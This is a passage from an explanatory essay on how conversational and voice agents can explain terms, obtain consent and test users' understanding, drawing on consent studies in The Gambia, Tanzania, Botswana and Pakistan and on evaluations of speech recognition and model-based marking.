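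In a second study, with 594 people, Leschanowsky and colleagues changed the speed at which a synthetic voice spoke the word "Accept" or "Decline". They expected the effect to depend on which word they changed, but the changes pushed people towards accepting. A provider could therefore bias its users' answers by accident, so it should test the recording as well as the script.

### A video for people who cannot read the form

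A short spoken request backed by a written policy does not help someone who cannot read the policy. Researchers in The Gambia have an even harder problem, because the main local languages have no standard written form. Field staff normally interpret an English information sheet aloud.

Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues (2014) replaced this with a video, described in *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population*. They started from the approved information sheet for a malaria drug trial. Members of the trial team acted out its eleven sections, animations showed side effects such as headaches, and native speakers recorded the narration in Mandinka, Fula and Wolof. Other native speakers then compared the narration with the English text. A further review still found that one narrator had used the words for lower abdominal pain where the sheet meant abdominal pain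 in general, and that the narration had left out nausea. In a pilot with 42 volunteers, about a tenth asked for changes to the Fula version, which was in a dialect they did not consider their own.

Nearly everyone in the pilot misunderstood randomisation. On one of the two questions about it, "I don't know" earned one point and a correct answer at least three, but the average score was 0.02, so almost everyone gave a wrong answer rather than saying they didn't know.

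The team then tested the video in a randomised trial, reported in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015). They enrolled 311 adults who were eligible for the malaria trial, more than three quarters of whom had no formal schooling. Half watched the video on a laptop in the language they preferred, and half heard the usual oral explanation from a trained member of staff. Both groups then answered 26 recorded questions, some open-ended.

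| | Video | Oral explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 155 | 156 |
| Length of the explanation | 19 min | 30–35 min |
| Median comprehension score on the day | 64% | 40% |
| Estimated time until the score fell by half | 67 days | 41 days |

The video group also scored higher at each weekly visit over the next four weeks. The last row of the table is less certain, because the researchers extrapolated it from those four weeks.

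In focus groups five weeks after enrolment, most people who had heard the oral explanation could not describe the risks, and most felt strongly that leaving a study early was morally wrong. Most of those who had watched a video knew that they could leave. One of them had assumed "that our doctors will be angry" but learned from the video that this was not so. People in both groups thought that signing the form or marking it with a thumbprint committed them to taking part. A spoken "I approve" could easily sound like the same kind of commitment, so an agent should explain the right to stop before asking the user to say it.

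This is strong evidence: it comes from a real trial and from the people whom written forms serve worst. It is weaker evidence for voice agents, because the video combined sound with pictures and the researchers did not test the sound alone. The group that relied on listening had a half-hour oral explanation with a trained speaker of their own language, and scored 40%.

In *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension* (2023), Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of consent to research in sub-Saharan Africa and concluded that literal translation is not enough. They want researchers to find out how participants understand the ideas and to negotiate the approach with communities. The Gambian video did some of this by showing scenes that people recognised.

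### A person to question

Of the 60 people in the focus groups who had watched the video, 42 found it clear and easy to understand. One who liked it still said, "I prefer face-to-face talking," explaining that a person could clear up whatever was confusing. Another found the narrator repetitive and boring.

An interactive agent could address the first complaint by taking questions, as Rumi did, and the second by skipping what someone already knows. But the Gambian researchers could correct the video before any participant saw it. If an agent composes its replies in Fula during the conversation, a reviewer will not catch that it left out a side effect until the person has heard the answer. It would be safer to play a recording that native speakers have checked, stop after each section for questions, and pass anything the agent is unsure about to a member of staff.

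All of this depends on whether the agent understands the question. Researchers usually measure this by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person spoke. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognition models on 39 African languages in *PazaBench*. The best models had a median word error rate of about a third. They got only about a tenth of the characters wrong, so many of the mistaken words were probably close to the right ones. In languages without a standard spelling, a word can also count as an error because the transcriber spelled it differently.

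People asking questions hesitate, restart and talk over noise, so their speech is harder to transcribe than reading aloud. *WaxalNet* (2026) tested spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Without further training on such recordings, the best model that covered all 19 got 52% of words wrong. The lowest error rate after such training was 31.5%. The training cut the error rate by 48.5 percentage points in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but did not help in Lingala.

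Speech recognition already works well for some languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compared commercial and open models on unscripted speech. The table gives the word error rates for Sahara-v2 (a model built for African languages), Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest open model tested.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omni-CTC 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 16.5% | 10.4% |
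| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Zulu | 25.6% | 23.7% | 20.2% |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | 29.6% | 36.1% |
| Hausa | 28.5% | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| Akan | 30.7% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Fulani | 35.2% | 72.9% | 55.7% |
| Average of 14 languages | 23.8% | 32.1% | 32.2% |

Awobade and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, and they cleaned the recordings partly by looking for clips on which their best-performing model did badly. The comparison may therefore make the winning model look better than it is. Gemini 3 Flash is also no longer Google's newest model. But the differences between languages are too large for either point to explain. An agent that works well in Swahili may be unusable in Fulani, also called Fula, which many of the Gambian participants spoke. The Fulani test had only 46 sentences, so its figures are rough, and a single figure cannot show how well the software handles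 each dialect.

A provider can reduce speech recognition errors by asking for one of two fixed answers, which are much easier to recognise than free speech, or by letting phone users press a key. When someone asks a question, the agent can repeat the question as it understood it and wait for a yes before answering. Where the error rate is as high as in Fulani, people would spend so long correcting the agent that the provider should use a human interpreter for questions.

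### Terms read aloud in Lahore

Pervez and colleagues used a language model to explain the terms of phone apps to 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan. They first showed the workers the privacy policy of a real finance app, in English. Eight could not read it at all, nine could make out only letters, and just two could read, understand and explain it. Twenty-eight did not remember any app ever asking them for permission, and nineteen had no idea why apps would ask. The workers' most common suggestions for how developers should tell them about data were by voice and in a short Urdu summary.

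The researchers then collected the policies of 50 apps, mostly for loans or other financial services. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each policy in at most 250 simple words, covering what the app collected, why, and the possible risks. The software translated the summary into everyday Urdu and converted it to speech. Two lawyers checked ten of the summaries and found nothing invented, although two summaries needed edits to clarify how the app shared data.

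Each worker looked at a finance app's page in the app store and rated their feelings about installing it as confident, neutral, cautious or distrustful. They did so again after hearing the summary, and a third time after seeing pictures of what could go wrong. Before the summary, 88% of the men and 73% of the women were confident. After it, 86% of the men and 42% of the women were cautious. After the pictures, more than 90% of both men and women were cautious.

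The summaries changed how people felt about the apps. It is unknown whether people understood the summaries, because the researchers did not ask them what data an app collected or who could see it. The study also had no comparison group. The same people gave three ratings in a row to researchers who had already interviewed them about the dangers of such apps, and some may have become more cautious because they could tell that this was the expected answer. The percentages are also unreliable, since the men's first ratings add up to more than 100% and 73% of the ten women is not a whole number.

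The pictures were deliberately alarming. The one about location showed a stranger tracking someone's home instead of a map pin. The researchers chose this approach because some lenders use borrowers' data to harass them and their relatives, and they found that 40 of the 50 apps asked for more access than they needed. But they acknowledge that such pictures could scare people away from legitimate services. Frightening people also influences their decision, even when the cause is good. A better test would have included a trustworthy app, because people who understand an explanation should become more wary of a predatory lender but not of an honest bank.

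The workers only listened, so the study also leaves open how well software would have understood questions in their own spoken Urdu.

### When someone else accepts the terms

Eight of the 34 workers had a relative or a shopkeeper install their apps for them. Pervez and colleagues call these people proxy installers. Permission requests usually appear during setup, so the proxy installer sees them instead of the user, which is probably why some workers remembered no permission requests. One worker trusted the arrangement because the girl who had downloaded her apps "told me my data is protected".

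The company will record that the user accepted, though she may never have known that anyone was asking. If so, she has not consented even on Millum and Bromwich's minimal account, because she does not know what she is supposed to have permitted. The proxy's understanding does not make up for this unless she authorized the proxy to decide for her, and asking someone to "put WhatsApp on my phone" hardly does that. A shopkeeper with customers waiting also has a strong reason to tap "Allow" and move on.

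People do sometimes want others to decide for them. Busisiwe and colleagues point out that in some communities a decision to join research is not solely the individual's. Seymour and colleagues note that the GDPR does not forbid people from authorizing someone else to consent for them, as long as the consent is still specific and informed. They recommend a larger role for third parties, but through tools that apply a person's general preferences, ideally run by consumer groups or charities. They also cite research in which about half of users still wanted to make such decisions themselves.

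In the Gambian trials, by contrast, participants who could not write pressed a thumb to the form in front of an impartial witness, who confirmed what happened but did not make the decision. A relative could also help an agent's user without deciding for them, by holding the phone and repeating the questions while the user answers.

Unlike an installation screen, a conversational agent will eventually talk with the person who uses the app. The provider can therefore treat acceptance during installation as provisional. When someone first speaks to the agent, it can ask whether they set up the app themselves. If they did not, it can explain the key points aloud in their language and ask for their decision before it stores anything or opens an account. It cannot be sure who is speaking, and a husband who installed the app for his wife may also answer for her. But the agent will at least have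 asked her, and the record will no longer contain only the shopkeeper's acceptance.

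## Testing whether the user has understood

If the agent explains its key points to the woman whose shopkeeper set up her phone and she says yes, the provider still does not know what she thinks she agreed to. Chatbots rarely try to find out on their own, so a provider that wants a check has to build one. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, several chatbots explained common cancer operations, and only one reply, from ChatGPT, included any attempt to gauge what the patient had understood.

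### Five ways to ask

The key point about training, for example, is that the company may use your chats for it unless you switch this off. An agent can check in five ways whether a user has understood this.

| Method | What the agent asks | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | "Do you understand that we may use your chats for training unless you switch this off?" | "Yes", which proves little |
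| Closed question | "True or false: we use your chats for training only if you switch training on." | False |
| Open question | "What might we do with your chats, besides answering you?" | "Train on them, unless I switch that off" |
| Teach-back | "I'd like to check that I explained this properly. How would you explain it to a friend?" | The same facts in the user's own words, if necessary after a correction |
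| Applying the term to a case | "You paste in a letter from your doctor and never touch the settings. Could we train on the letter?" | Yes |

Asking users whether they understand measures how well they think they understand. Some say yes because they believe it and others because saying no would be embarrassing or slow, and the agent cannot tell them apart. In a Romanian survey, *Understanding Informed Consent*, people rated their understanding of a consent scenario at 4.22 out of 5 on average, and 52% wanted no further explanation. They then answered an average of 6.8 of eight questions correctly, but more than a third got the hardest one wrong. An agent could not use the group's high confidence to identify who was mistaken or what they had misunderstood.

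A closed question is quick, and software can mark it without judgment. But it shows the user the right answer, so they only have to recognise it or guess. The wording also matters. "True or false: we may use your chats for training" would be nearly useless, because it repeats the key point and leaves out the switch. The version in the table detects the most important mistake, thinking that training is off until the user turns it on.

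An open question makes the user recall the fact being tested and can reveal mistakes that the provider did not anticipate, but somebody then has to judge the answer.

Teach-back starts with an open question and continues until the user gets it right. Coleman (2026), in *Assessing patients' understanding*, recommended it to a bioethics conference as a quick and inexpensive way to replace patients' own reports with an objective measure. Suppose Daniel, the user who thought deleted chats vanish at once, tells the budgeting assistant, "You learn from my chats, but I can delete them if I don't like it." The agent should confirm that the first half is right, explain that deleting a chat does not undo training and that only the setting stops it, and then ask what he would do to keep next month's chats out. At the outset, the agent also takes responsibility for any confusion by presenting the exercise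 as a check on its own explanation, so that Daniel does not feel he is being tested.

Teach-back teaches the user as well as testing them, which makes the recorded answers harder to interpret. Daniel gives his second answer seconds after the agent told him what to say. The provider should store his first answer separately, because only that one shows how well the original explanation worked.

The last method is to describe a situation that the explanation did not mention and ask the user what would happen. Researchers often call such a situation a vignette. The question can be closed, as in the table, or open ("What could happen to the letter?").

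### What eighty women in Mwanza understood

MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) compared the results of three of the methods on the same material in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*. They recruited 80 women aged 18 to 35 in the Mwanza region of Tanzania, none of whom had taken part in clinical research, and took them through consent for an imaginary trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. A research assistant read the form aloud in Kiswahili. The English version was 4,705 words long. Two thirds of the women had no more than primary schooling, though all but three could read a simple sentence.

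The researchers had divided the form into 39 points under seven headings. They randomly assigned half the women to true-or-false questions, one for each point, such as "Everyone receives a drug in the pill" (false). The other half answered open questions, such as "What are the risks of being in this study?", with prompts like "Anything else?", and the interviewer noted which of the 39 points each woman mentioned. Afterwards every woman heard an accurate statement of each point and rated how easy it was to understand. The table gives the average number of points women got right, or rated as easy.

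| Part of the form | Points | True-or-false group: correct | Open-question group: correct | True-or-false group: felt easy | Open-question group: felt easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Procedures | 9 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Risks | 8 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Benefits | 8 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Confidentiality | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Whom to contact | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
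| Freedom to refuse or leave | 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 39 | 32.4 (83%) | 23.8 (61%) | 34.4 (88%) | 33.4 (86%) |

Women in both groups rated their own understanding at around 34 points. That was 2 points above the tested score for those who answered true-or-false questions and nearly 10 above it for those who answered open ones. The American readers of Emanuel and colleagues' consent forms also rated their understanding higher than they scored. In Mwanza, the women gave each rating just after hearing the correct statement, which may have raised the ratings, since a sentence can seem easy once someone has read it out.

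The two tested scores differ by more than 8 points even though the groups received the same explanation and were assigned at random. Some of the difference must come from guessing, because a woman who knows nothing about a statement has an even chance of judging it correctly. MacQueen and colleagues did not correct for guessing, so the calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their averages.

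Let K be the number of points that a woman knows. She answers those correctly and guesses the other 39 − K, getting half of them right:

32.4 = K + (39 − K) ÷ 2, so K = 2 × 32.4 − 39 = 25.8

If 6.6 answers were wrong, about 6.6 were probably lucky guesses, which leaves 25.8 points, or 66%, for answers people knew. That is close to the 61% from the open questions, so guessing could account for about three quarters of the gap. Luck matters less when there are more options. The general correction divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options, then subtracts the result from the number of right answers. On questions with four choices, three wrong answers therefore imply one lucky guess.

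The correction assumes that every wrong answer is an unlucky guess, but a woman who firmly believes that every pill contains the drug gets that question wrong without guessing. The more errors of this kind there were, the fewer correct answers were lucky guesses, and the closer the true figure is to 83%. People who are unsure may also tend to say "true", and 27 of the 39 statements were true, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored 69%. The pattern in the table fits this habit, since women did best on the two contact questions, both true, and worst on freedom to refuse or leave, where two of the three statements were false. If every woman had said "true" whenever she did not know, the average score would imply that women knew only about 18 points. That is unlikely, because women in the other group, who had no statements to agree with, came up with almost 24.

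The open questions, by contrast, may understate comprehension. MacQueen and colleagues note that this could happen if, for example, custom makes women reticent with an interviewer. A single question about benefits, with a few prompts, was also meant to elicit eight separate points, and the average there was 45%, the lowest in the table. A woman who knew about the free condoms may not have thought them worth mentioning. Average comprehension in Mwanza therefore probably lay between 61% and 83%.

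An agent's designers can avoid both faults fairly easily. They can balance true statements with false ones, offer "I'm not sure" as an answer, and ask one open question for each key point instead of a single question covering eight. But they cannot use the guessing correction on an individual, because it estimates how much a group knew. If Daniel gets one true-or-false question right, the correction cannot show whether he knew the answer or guessed.

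### Mistakes that a checklist misses

Lindegger and colleagues had already compared four ways of assessing understanding in South Africa, in a 2006 paper called "Beyond the checklist". Their 59 participants were mostly candidates for HIV vaccine trials who had attended information sessions, and 92% had finished high school. The researchers judged whether understanding of seven topics, such as placebos and the right to withdraw, was "good enough" for informed consent. According to *HIV vaccine trials*, an aidsmap news report on the study, 86% met that standard by their own ratings, and 82% did on a checklist of three true-or-false statements per topic. The figure fell to 69% when participants explained the trial as if to a friend, and to 67% when they had to work out what would or should happen to an invented participant.

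The individual mistakes are more worrying than the averages. One person passed the checklist on placebos but then said they could not tell a placebo from the vaccine and thought both gave protection. A participant in a prevention trial who believes this may take risks with HIV that neither the vaccine nor the placebo will protect against. Another passed on false-positive tests, which can occur because a vaccine may produce antibodies that an HIV test picks up, but then took such a result as a sign that the woman "was not faithful". A provider writing true-or-false statements would not have thought to include one about faithfulness. In a later pilot, Lindegger (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding*, again found that closed questions inflated scores and preferred a test that combined closed and open questions.

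Testing can also expose a bad explanation. Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues (2002), in *Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country*, required volunteers for a study of HIV transmission in Haiti to pass an oral examination on the consent form before enrolling. Three of the first 15 volunteers passed after one meeting with a physician. Of the next 30, who had three meetings with a counsellor, 24 passed. Mantell, reporting on the study for SciDev.Net, adds that the counsellor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra time, the counsellor or the props made the difference. But the first group's low pass rate is hard to blame on the volunteers' abilities, because people recruited for the same study passed four times as often with more help.

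The answers to a test can show what needs further explanation. In a hospital HIV-screening programme described in *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, a counsellor asked each woman eight questions, chosen from an earlier set of 17, and could correct any misunderstandings before she signed. An agent can do this more easily than a paper questionnaire can, because it can mark each answer immediately and explain further in the same conversation.

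### Checking that the questions work

A wrong answer may mean that the user misunderstood the terms, or that the question was confusing. Psychologists call the work of telling these apart validation. *An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents* (Afolabi, Rennie and colleagues, 2018) describes what it took to adapt the recorded questionnaire from The Gambia for a study of HIV testing among adolescents in rural western Kenya.

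The researchers rewrote the questions to match the Kenyan study, and two bioethicists and the questionnaire's original developer checked that they were clear and covered the right topics. Translators then put the questions into Luo and Swahili, and other translators put them back into English to reveal any change of meaning. Local parents and young people tried out the questionnaire and commented on it. The team then reworded the answers to one question, dropped another question, and clarified the consent form.

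The resulting 25 questions went to 235 people, 2 to 4 weeks after they had given consent. The researchers looked for questions that almost everyone got right or almost everyone got wrong, since neither kind separates people who understand from people who don't. On eight questions, more than 80% of at least one group (adolescents, young adults or parents) answered correctly. On nine, fewer than 20% did, and these included all seven open questions. To check whether people would give the same answers again, the researchers had 74 of them retake the test a week or two later. Answers to most questions were moderately or strongly stable. The researchers include among these an open question on the study's purpose with a correlation of −0.92, but a negative correlation would mean that people who did well the first time tended to do badly the second, so the figure is either a misprint or no sign of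 stability.

Afolabi and colleagues responded to poor results on the open questions by making them multiple-choice. They acknowledged that open questions are ideally the better test, but people had found it hard and off-putting to write answers down or dictate them to staff. The change was reasonable for a computerised questionnaire, but some participants may have done badly because they did not know the answers, and a multiple-choice version would partly hide that. Participants had had weeks to forget, and more than half of the parents had signed a form that their child brought home, with no staff present.

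Much of the difficulty came from having to write, which a voice agent makes unnecessary. The rest of the Kenyan procedure suits an agent well. A provider can also check the questions by giving them to people who have never seen its terms. If they score as well as its users, the questions measure common sense rather than understanding of the terms.

### Letting a model write the questions

A language model can draft the questions. Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *The use of large language models*, had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of 91 cancer trials. An oncologist supplied an example question on each of 15 topics, such as the study's purpose, risks and cost, and GPT-4 wrote a matching question for each trial, which produced 1,335 usable questions. The researchers paid for answers from 504 people on a medical annotation platform, who could consult the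 forms. On 97.9% of the questions, their most common answer was the one GPT-4 had marked as correct.

The team examined by hand the 78 questions on which readers disagreed most with GPT-4 and with one another. In 27 cases the readers were wrong. In 18, GPT-4 had asked about information that the form did not contain. GPT-4 had also written ten questions with more than one right answer and marked the wrong answer in seven. In 13 cases the disagreement came from an ambiguous term, and in three the form was not in English. Nobody checked the remaining questions by hand, so there may have been other errors that readers and GPT-4 shared. Four other language models also tended to reject the faulty questions, so a provider could use a second model to check questions cheaply.

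The readers could look up the answers, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 wrote answerable questions, but not that the questions would reveal whether a patient had understood. Several of the oncologist's examples concern facts that few patients would base a decision on, such as how many people would take part. The provider has to choose what is worth asking, and has already done so if it has a list of key points.

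A budgeting assistant with eleven key points might need forty or fifty questions, few enough for a lawyer to read every one. Letting the model invent questions during the conversation would be riskier, but the questions could then refer to the user's own situation: "You connected your bank account on Tuesday. Can I see what you spent last month?" Templates make this safer. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of programmers who work with AI, a model filled in templates to produce questions about each person's own code. The researchers reviewed 40 of the code-reasoning questions by hand and found every answer correct, although one question concerned the wrong piece of code.

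### Letting a model mark the answers

Marking is harder, at least for open questions. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) had several language models mark 152 Israeli high-school students' answers to two biology questions, one on smoking and one on anaemia. An expert had marked each answer against ten yes-or-no criteria. The researchers gave the language models instructions and ten marked examples for each criterion. They also tested a second human expert and a much smaller model that they had trained on 669 other students' marked answers. The table shows how many of the ten criteria, on average, each marker judged differently from the first expert.

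| Question and first expert's score | Second human | Small trained model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 0 out of 10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoking, 5 out of 10 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Smoking, 10 out of 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia, 0 out of 10 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia, 5 out of 10 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Anaemia, 10 out of 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

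GPT-5.2 marked completely right answers almost perfectly and did well on completely wrong ones. On half-right answers, it misjudged more than two criteria in ten, while the second human rarely made a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the general-purpose models on smoking and by far the worst on anaemia, where it credited answers that met none of the criteria with meeting more than five. Stronger models have appeared since, but GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o, so a provider cannot count on an upgrade to fix these errors. The researchers had written their instructions for GPT-4o, and better ones might have helped. They suggest letting the software mark the clear cases and having people mark the ones in between.

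An agent should expect half-right answers about its terms, like Daniel's. Unlike an examiner marking written exams, it can ask a follow-up question. If it does so whenever it is in doubt, its weakness at judging half-right answers should do less harm, though none of these studies tested this.

Generous marking is the more dangerous error for consent because it lets through people who have misunderstood, and it also benefits the provider. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from British universities. All three marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, so combining their marks did not remove the error. Marking essays requires much broader judgment than marking an answer about a training setting, so the size of the error may not carry over. But a provider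 that plans to have three models vote on whether a user has understood should not assume that their mistakes will cancel out.

Two other results suggest that a structured marking guide and questions with clearly right or wrong answers would make the marking easier. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), which covers 1,200 answers, a structured guide brought every model's marks closer to those of the human markers. The best model's marks had a correlation of 0.888 with the humans' marks, against 0.949 between the humans, and agreement was highest on the questions that required the least thought. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026), models graded answers with the same content but different surface style. The models marked down non-native phrasing in essays, even when told not to, but hardly did so in mathematics and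 programming, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

A provider can bring its key points closer to that second kind by splitting each into criteria. The training point has three: the company may train on the user's chats, it does so by default, and the user can switch it off. The model marks each criterion as present or absent and quotes the user's words that justify the mark. Daniel's answer, "you learn from my chats, but I can delete them", meets the first and fails the third, and the quality of his English does not affect the marks.

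*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can manage narrow checks like these. The researchers work for Veris AI, a company that simulates conversations to test AI agents. They simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line and used a language model to check each transcript, together with a log of the agent's actions, against explicit requirements, including that the agent obtain the caller's consent before acting. Across 744 checks, the model agreed with a conventional program 99.1% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, including those of a second model, they found that the model was right in seven and the program in eight. Meyer and colleagues point out that agreement between two fallible methods is not the same as accuracy.

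The study's checks mostly concerned what the agent had said and done, which is easier to verify than what a caller has understood. A provider could use the same technique to confirm that its agent asked the test question before it recorded a yes. The study also offers a parallel to users' feeling that they have understood. The simulated callers, themselves run by a language model, declared their goals met on 2,072 calls, and 54.2% of those calls had failed. A caller who hears the agent say that a payment is recorded cannot see whether it is.

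Transcribing spoken answers adds another source of error. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, a review, cites word error rates of 10% to 15% for structured clinical conversations and considers this accurate enough to judge a patient's meaning. That is probably true of a long explanation, but the meaning of an answer on the training point can depend on one short word, such as "unless". The agent should therefore repeat what it heard before marking the answer.

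A model that marks users' answers can fail in each of the ways that Bierer and colleagues list for language models in consent work. It can praise a fact that is not in the terms, overlook the missing half of an answer, or mark down people who speak differently. The provider can measure each of these failures before launch by having two people mark a few hundred real answers and comparing the model's marks with theirs in each language. An audit has to take into account that even a small error rate produces many errors across millions of users.

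### Right answers without understanding

One objection to these tests is that a user can give a correct answer without understanding it. Someone who has just read "we may use your chats for training unless you switch this off" can repeat it without knowing what training is. Teach-back is especially open to this objection because it asks users to restate what the agent has just told them.

A test that asks only factual questions may overstate how well people have understood. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compares two ways of explaining a study of childhood arthritis. Participants answered about 90% of the 11 factual questions correctly, whichever explanation they had received. Only about 35% correctly answered the twelfth question, which required them to draw an inference.

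A single hard question is weak evidence of a gap between recall and understanding, because it may have been badly worded. *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, which reports a trial in northern Ethiopia, scored the two separately and found them almost equal. Among people whose consent process had been adapted to the community, the average scores were 73.2% for recall and 73.0% for understanding. Among the rest, they were 44.8% and 45.6%. But equal averages can hide some people who recall without understanding and others who understand without recalling.

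The best reply is to test with cases. The explanation did not mention the doctor's letter, so a user cannot copy the answer from it. She has to work out that "chats" includes a document she pastes in, and that "unless you switch this off" applies to settings she has left alone. Lindegger and colleagues' participants did worse on such cases than on the checklist, which is what we would expect if some of them had passed the checklist by recognition alone. The case must be new to the user, and the agent must not help her answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of whether a chatbot helped people understand another AI's decisions, used cases that the participants had not seen and switched the chatbot off during the test.

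Application questions have drawbacks too. A user who knows the terms may still be confused by an unfamiliar scenario, so the scenario has to be short and ordinary. Judging by the Linux examinations, models also mark demanding answers less reliably. Both problems shrink if the agent asks a yes-or-no question and then asks why, because the yes or no can be marked without judgment and the explanation shows whether the user was guessing.

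Someone who passes this test by correctly predicting what will happen to the letter might still be unable to explain how training changes a model, but that hardly matters for consent. She is permitting the company to do certain things, and if she can tell what it may do in cases she has not met before, she knows what she is permitting.

A user could also have another AI answer the agent's questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that, in an online survey, 67.4% of respondents suspected of using a language model answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The lower score is surprising because language models can easily answer such questions, but the suspected respondents may have been careless in general and answered that question themselves. A correct answer pasted from another AI is evidence only of what that AI understood, so an agent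 that notices pasted text can ask its next question about a new case.

Wrong answers can also mislead. MacQueen and colleagues observe that women who doubt that they can refuse a trial without losing care may understand the form but have reason not to believe it, if clinics do treat trial participants better. Similarly, a user might tell the budgeting assistant, "You'll train on the letter whatever I choose." The assistant should ask her what the terms promise, rather than mark this as a misunderstanding and repeat the explanation. If she can say, it should record that she understands the promise but does not trust it.

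## Setting a pass mark, and what to do when users fail or forget

When an agent tests a user's understanding, its provider has to decide how many mistakes to accept. Medical researchers have set different pass marks. *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, a Kenyan study of possible vaccine volunteers, required 8 right answers out of 10. The Indian HIV-screening programme in *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India* required 6 out of 8. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, an American study run through a phone app, required all 4. A mark of around 80% looks like a habit borrowed from school exams. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of Romanian participants, had no validated cut-off for judging whether they had understood enough.

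### Sixteen out of twenty

A tuberculosis trial in Botswana is the closest precedent for a test that decides whether someone may consent. From 2004 to 2009, researchers gave adults with HIV either six or 36 months of isoniazid, a drug that prevents tuberculosis. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analysed the quiz that every volunteer had to pass after discussing the consent form. It had 20 true-or-false statements, in English or Setswana, and the pass mark was 16. Anyone who failed went over the trial with a nurse and took the quiz again, and anyone who failed twice could not join the trial.

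Of the 1,835 participants in the analysis, 80% passed at the first attempt and 19% at the second, though the second figure is less certain because the data include only 96 second quizzes. Another 25 people failed twice and could not join. The median score was 17, and 15 among those who failed at first, so many people passed or failed by one or two answers.

A volunteer can easily get one or two answers right by luck. Suppose she needs 16 right answers out of 20 to pass and tosses a coin for each one she doesn't know. If she knows none, at least 16 of her 20 guesses must be right. That happens in 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible outcomes, or 0.6% of the time. If she knows 12, only four or more of her eight guesses must be right. That happens in 163 of the 256 possible outcomes, or 64% of the time. If she takes the test again knowing no more than before, her chance of passing at least once is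 1 − 0.363², or 87%.

The table repeats the calculation for other volunteers, and for questions with four equally tempting options.

| Answers known, out of 20 | True-or-false, one attempt | True-or-false, two attempts | Four options, one attempt | Four options, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 19% | 35% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 38% | 61% | 2% | 4% |
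| 12 | 64% | 87% | 11% | 21% |
| 14 | 89% | 99% | 47% | 71% |

The Botswana quiz therefore kept out people who understood almost nothing, but it was likely to admit someone who knew 12 of the 20 facts. Giving each question four possible answers instead of two would have cut her chance of passing within two attempts from 87% to 21%. Both figures are for someone who guesses when she doesn't know the answer, and her chances would be lower if she firmly believed a wrong one.

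The second attempts in the table also assume fresh questions, but volunteers in Botswana repeated the same quiz. Anyone who learns that her answer to a true-or-false question was wrong also learns the right one, so she can pass the second time by remembering corrections she has not understood. With fresh questions on the same facts, the woman who had learned nothing from the nurse would still have had her original 64%.

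Requiring every answer to be right makes passing by luck much rarer still. The volunteer who knows 12 of the 20 answers would pass a true-or-false quiz by guessing the rest once in 256 attempts. But this rule also fails people who understand. Someone who knows all 20 answers but misreads one question in fifty would fail a third of the time. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* (Hodgson, Juma and colleagues, 2015) describes such a rule in Nairobi, where healthy volunteers agreed to be infected with malaria. All 146 people who came for screening had finished secondary school, and researchers had recruited mainly through medical schools. None of them got every answer right the first time, and 55% needed all three permitted attempts.

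### Which mistakes matter

A total score counts all mistakes equally. For some of the statements, the table gives the share of the Botswana volunteers who judged each one correctly at enrolment.

| Statement, in brief | In English | In Setswana |
|---|---|---|
| The study is about preventing tuberculosis in people with HIV (true) | 97% | 90% |
| I can refuse to continue at any time (true) | 77% | 76% |
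| I must keep taking the medicine even if it makes me ill (false) | 77% | 69% |
| I will know whether I am taking a sugar pill (false) | 64% | 65% |
| A placebo is a sugar pill (true) | 78% | 82% |
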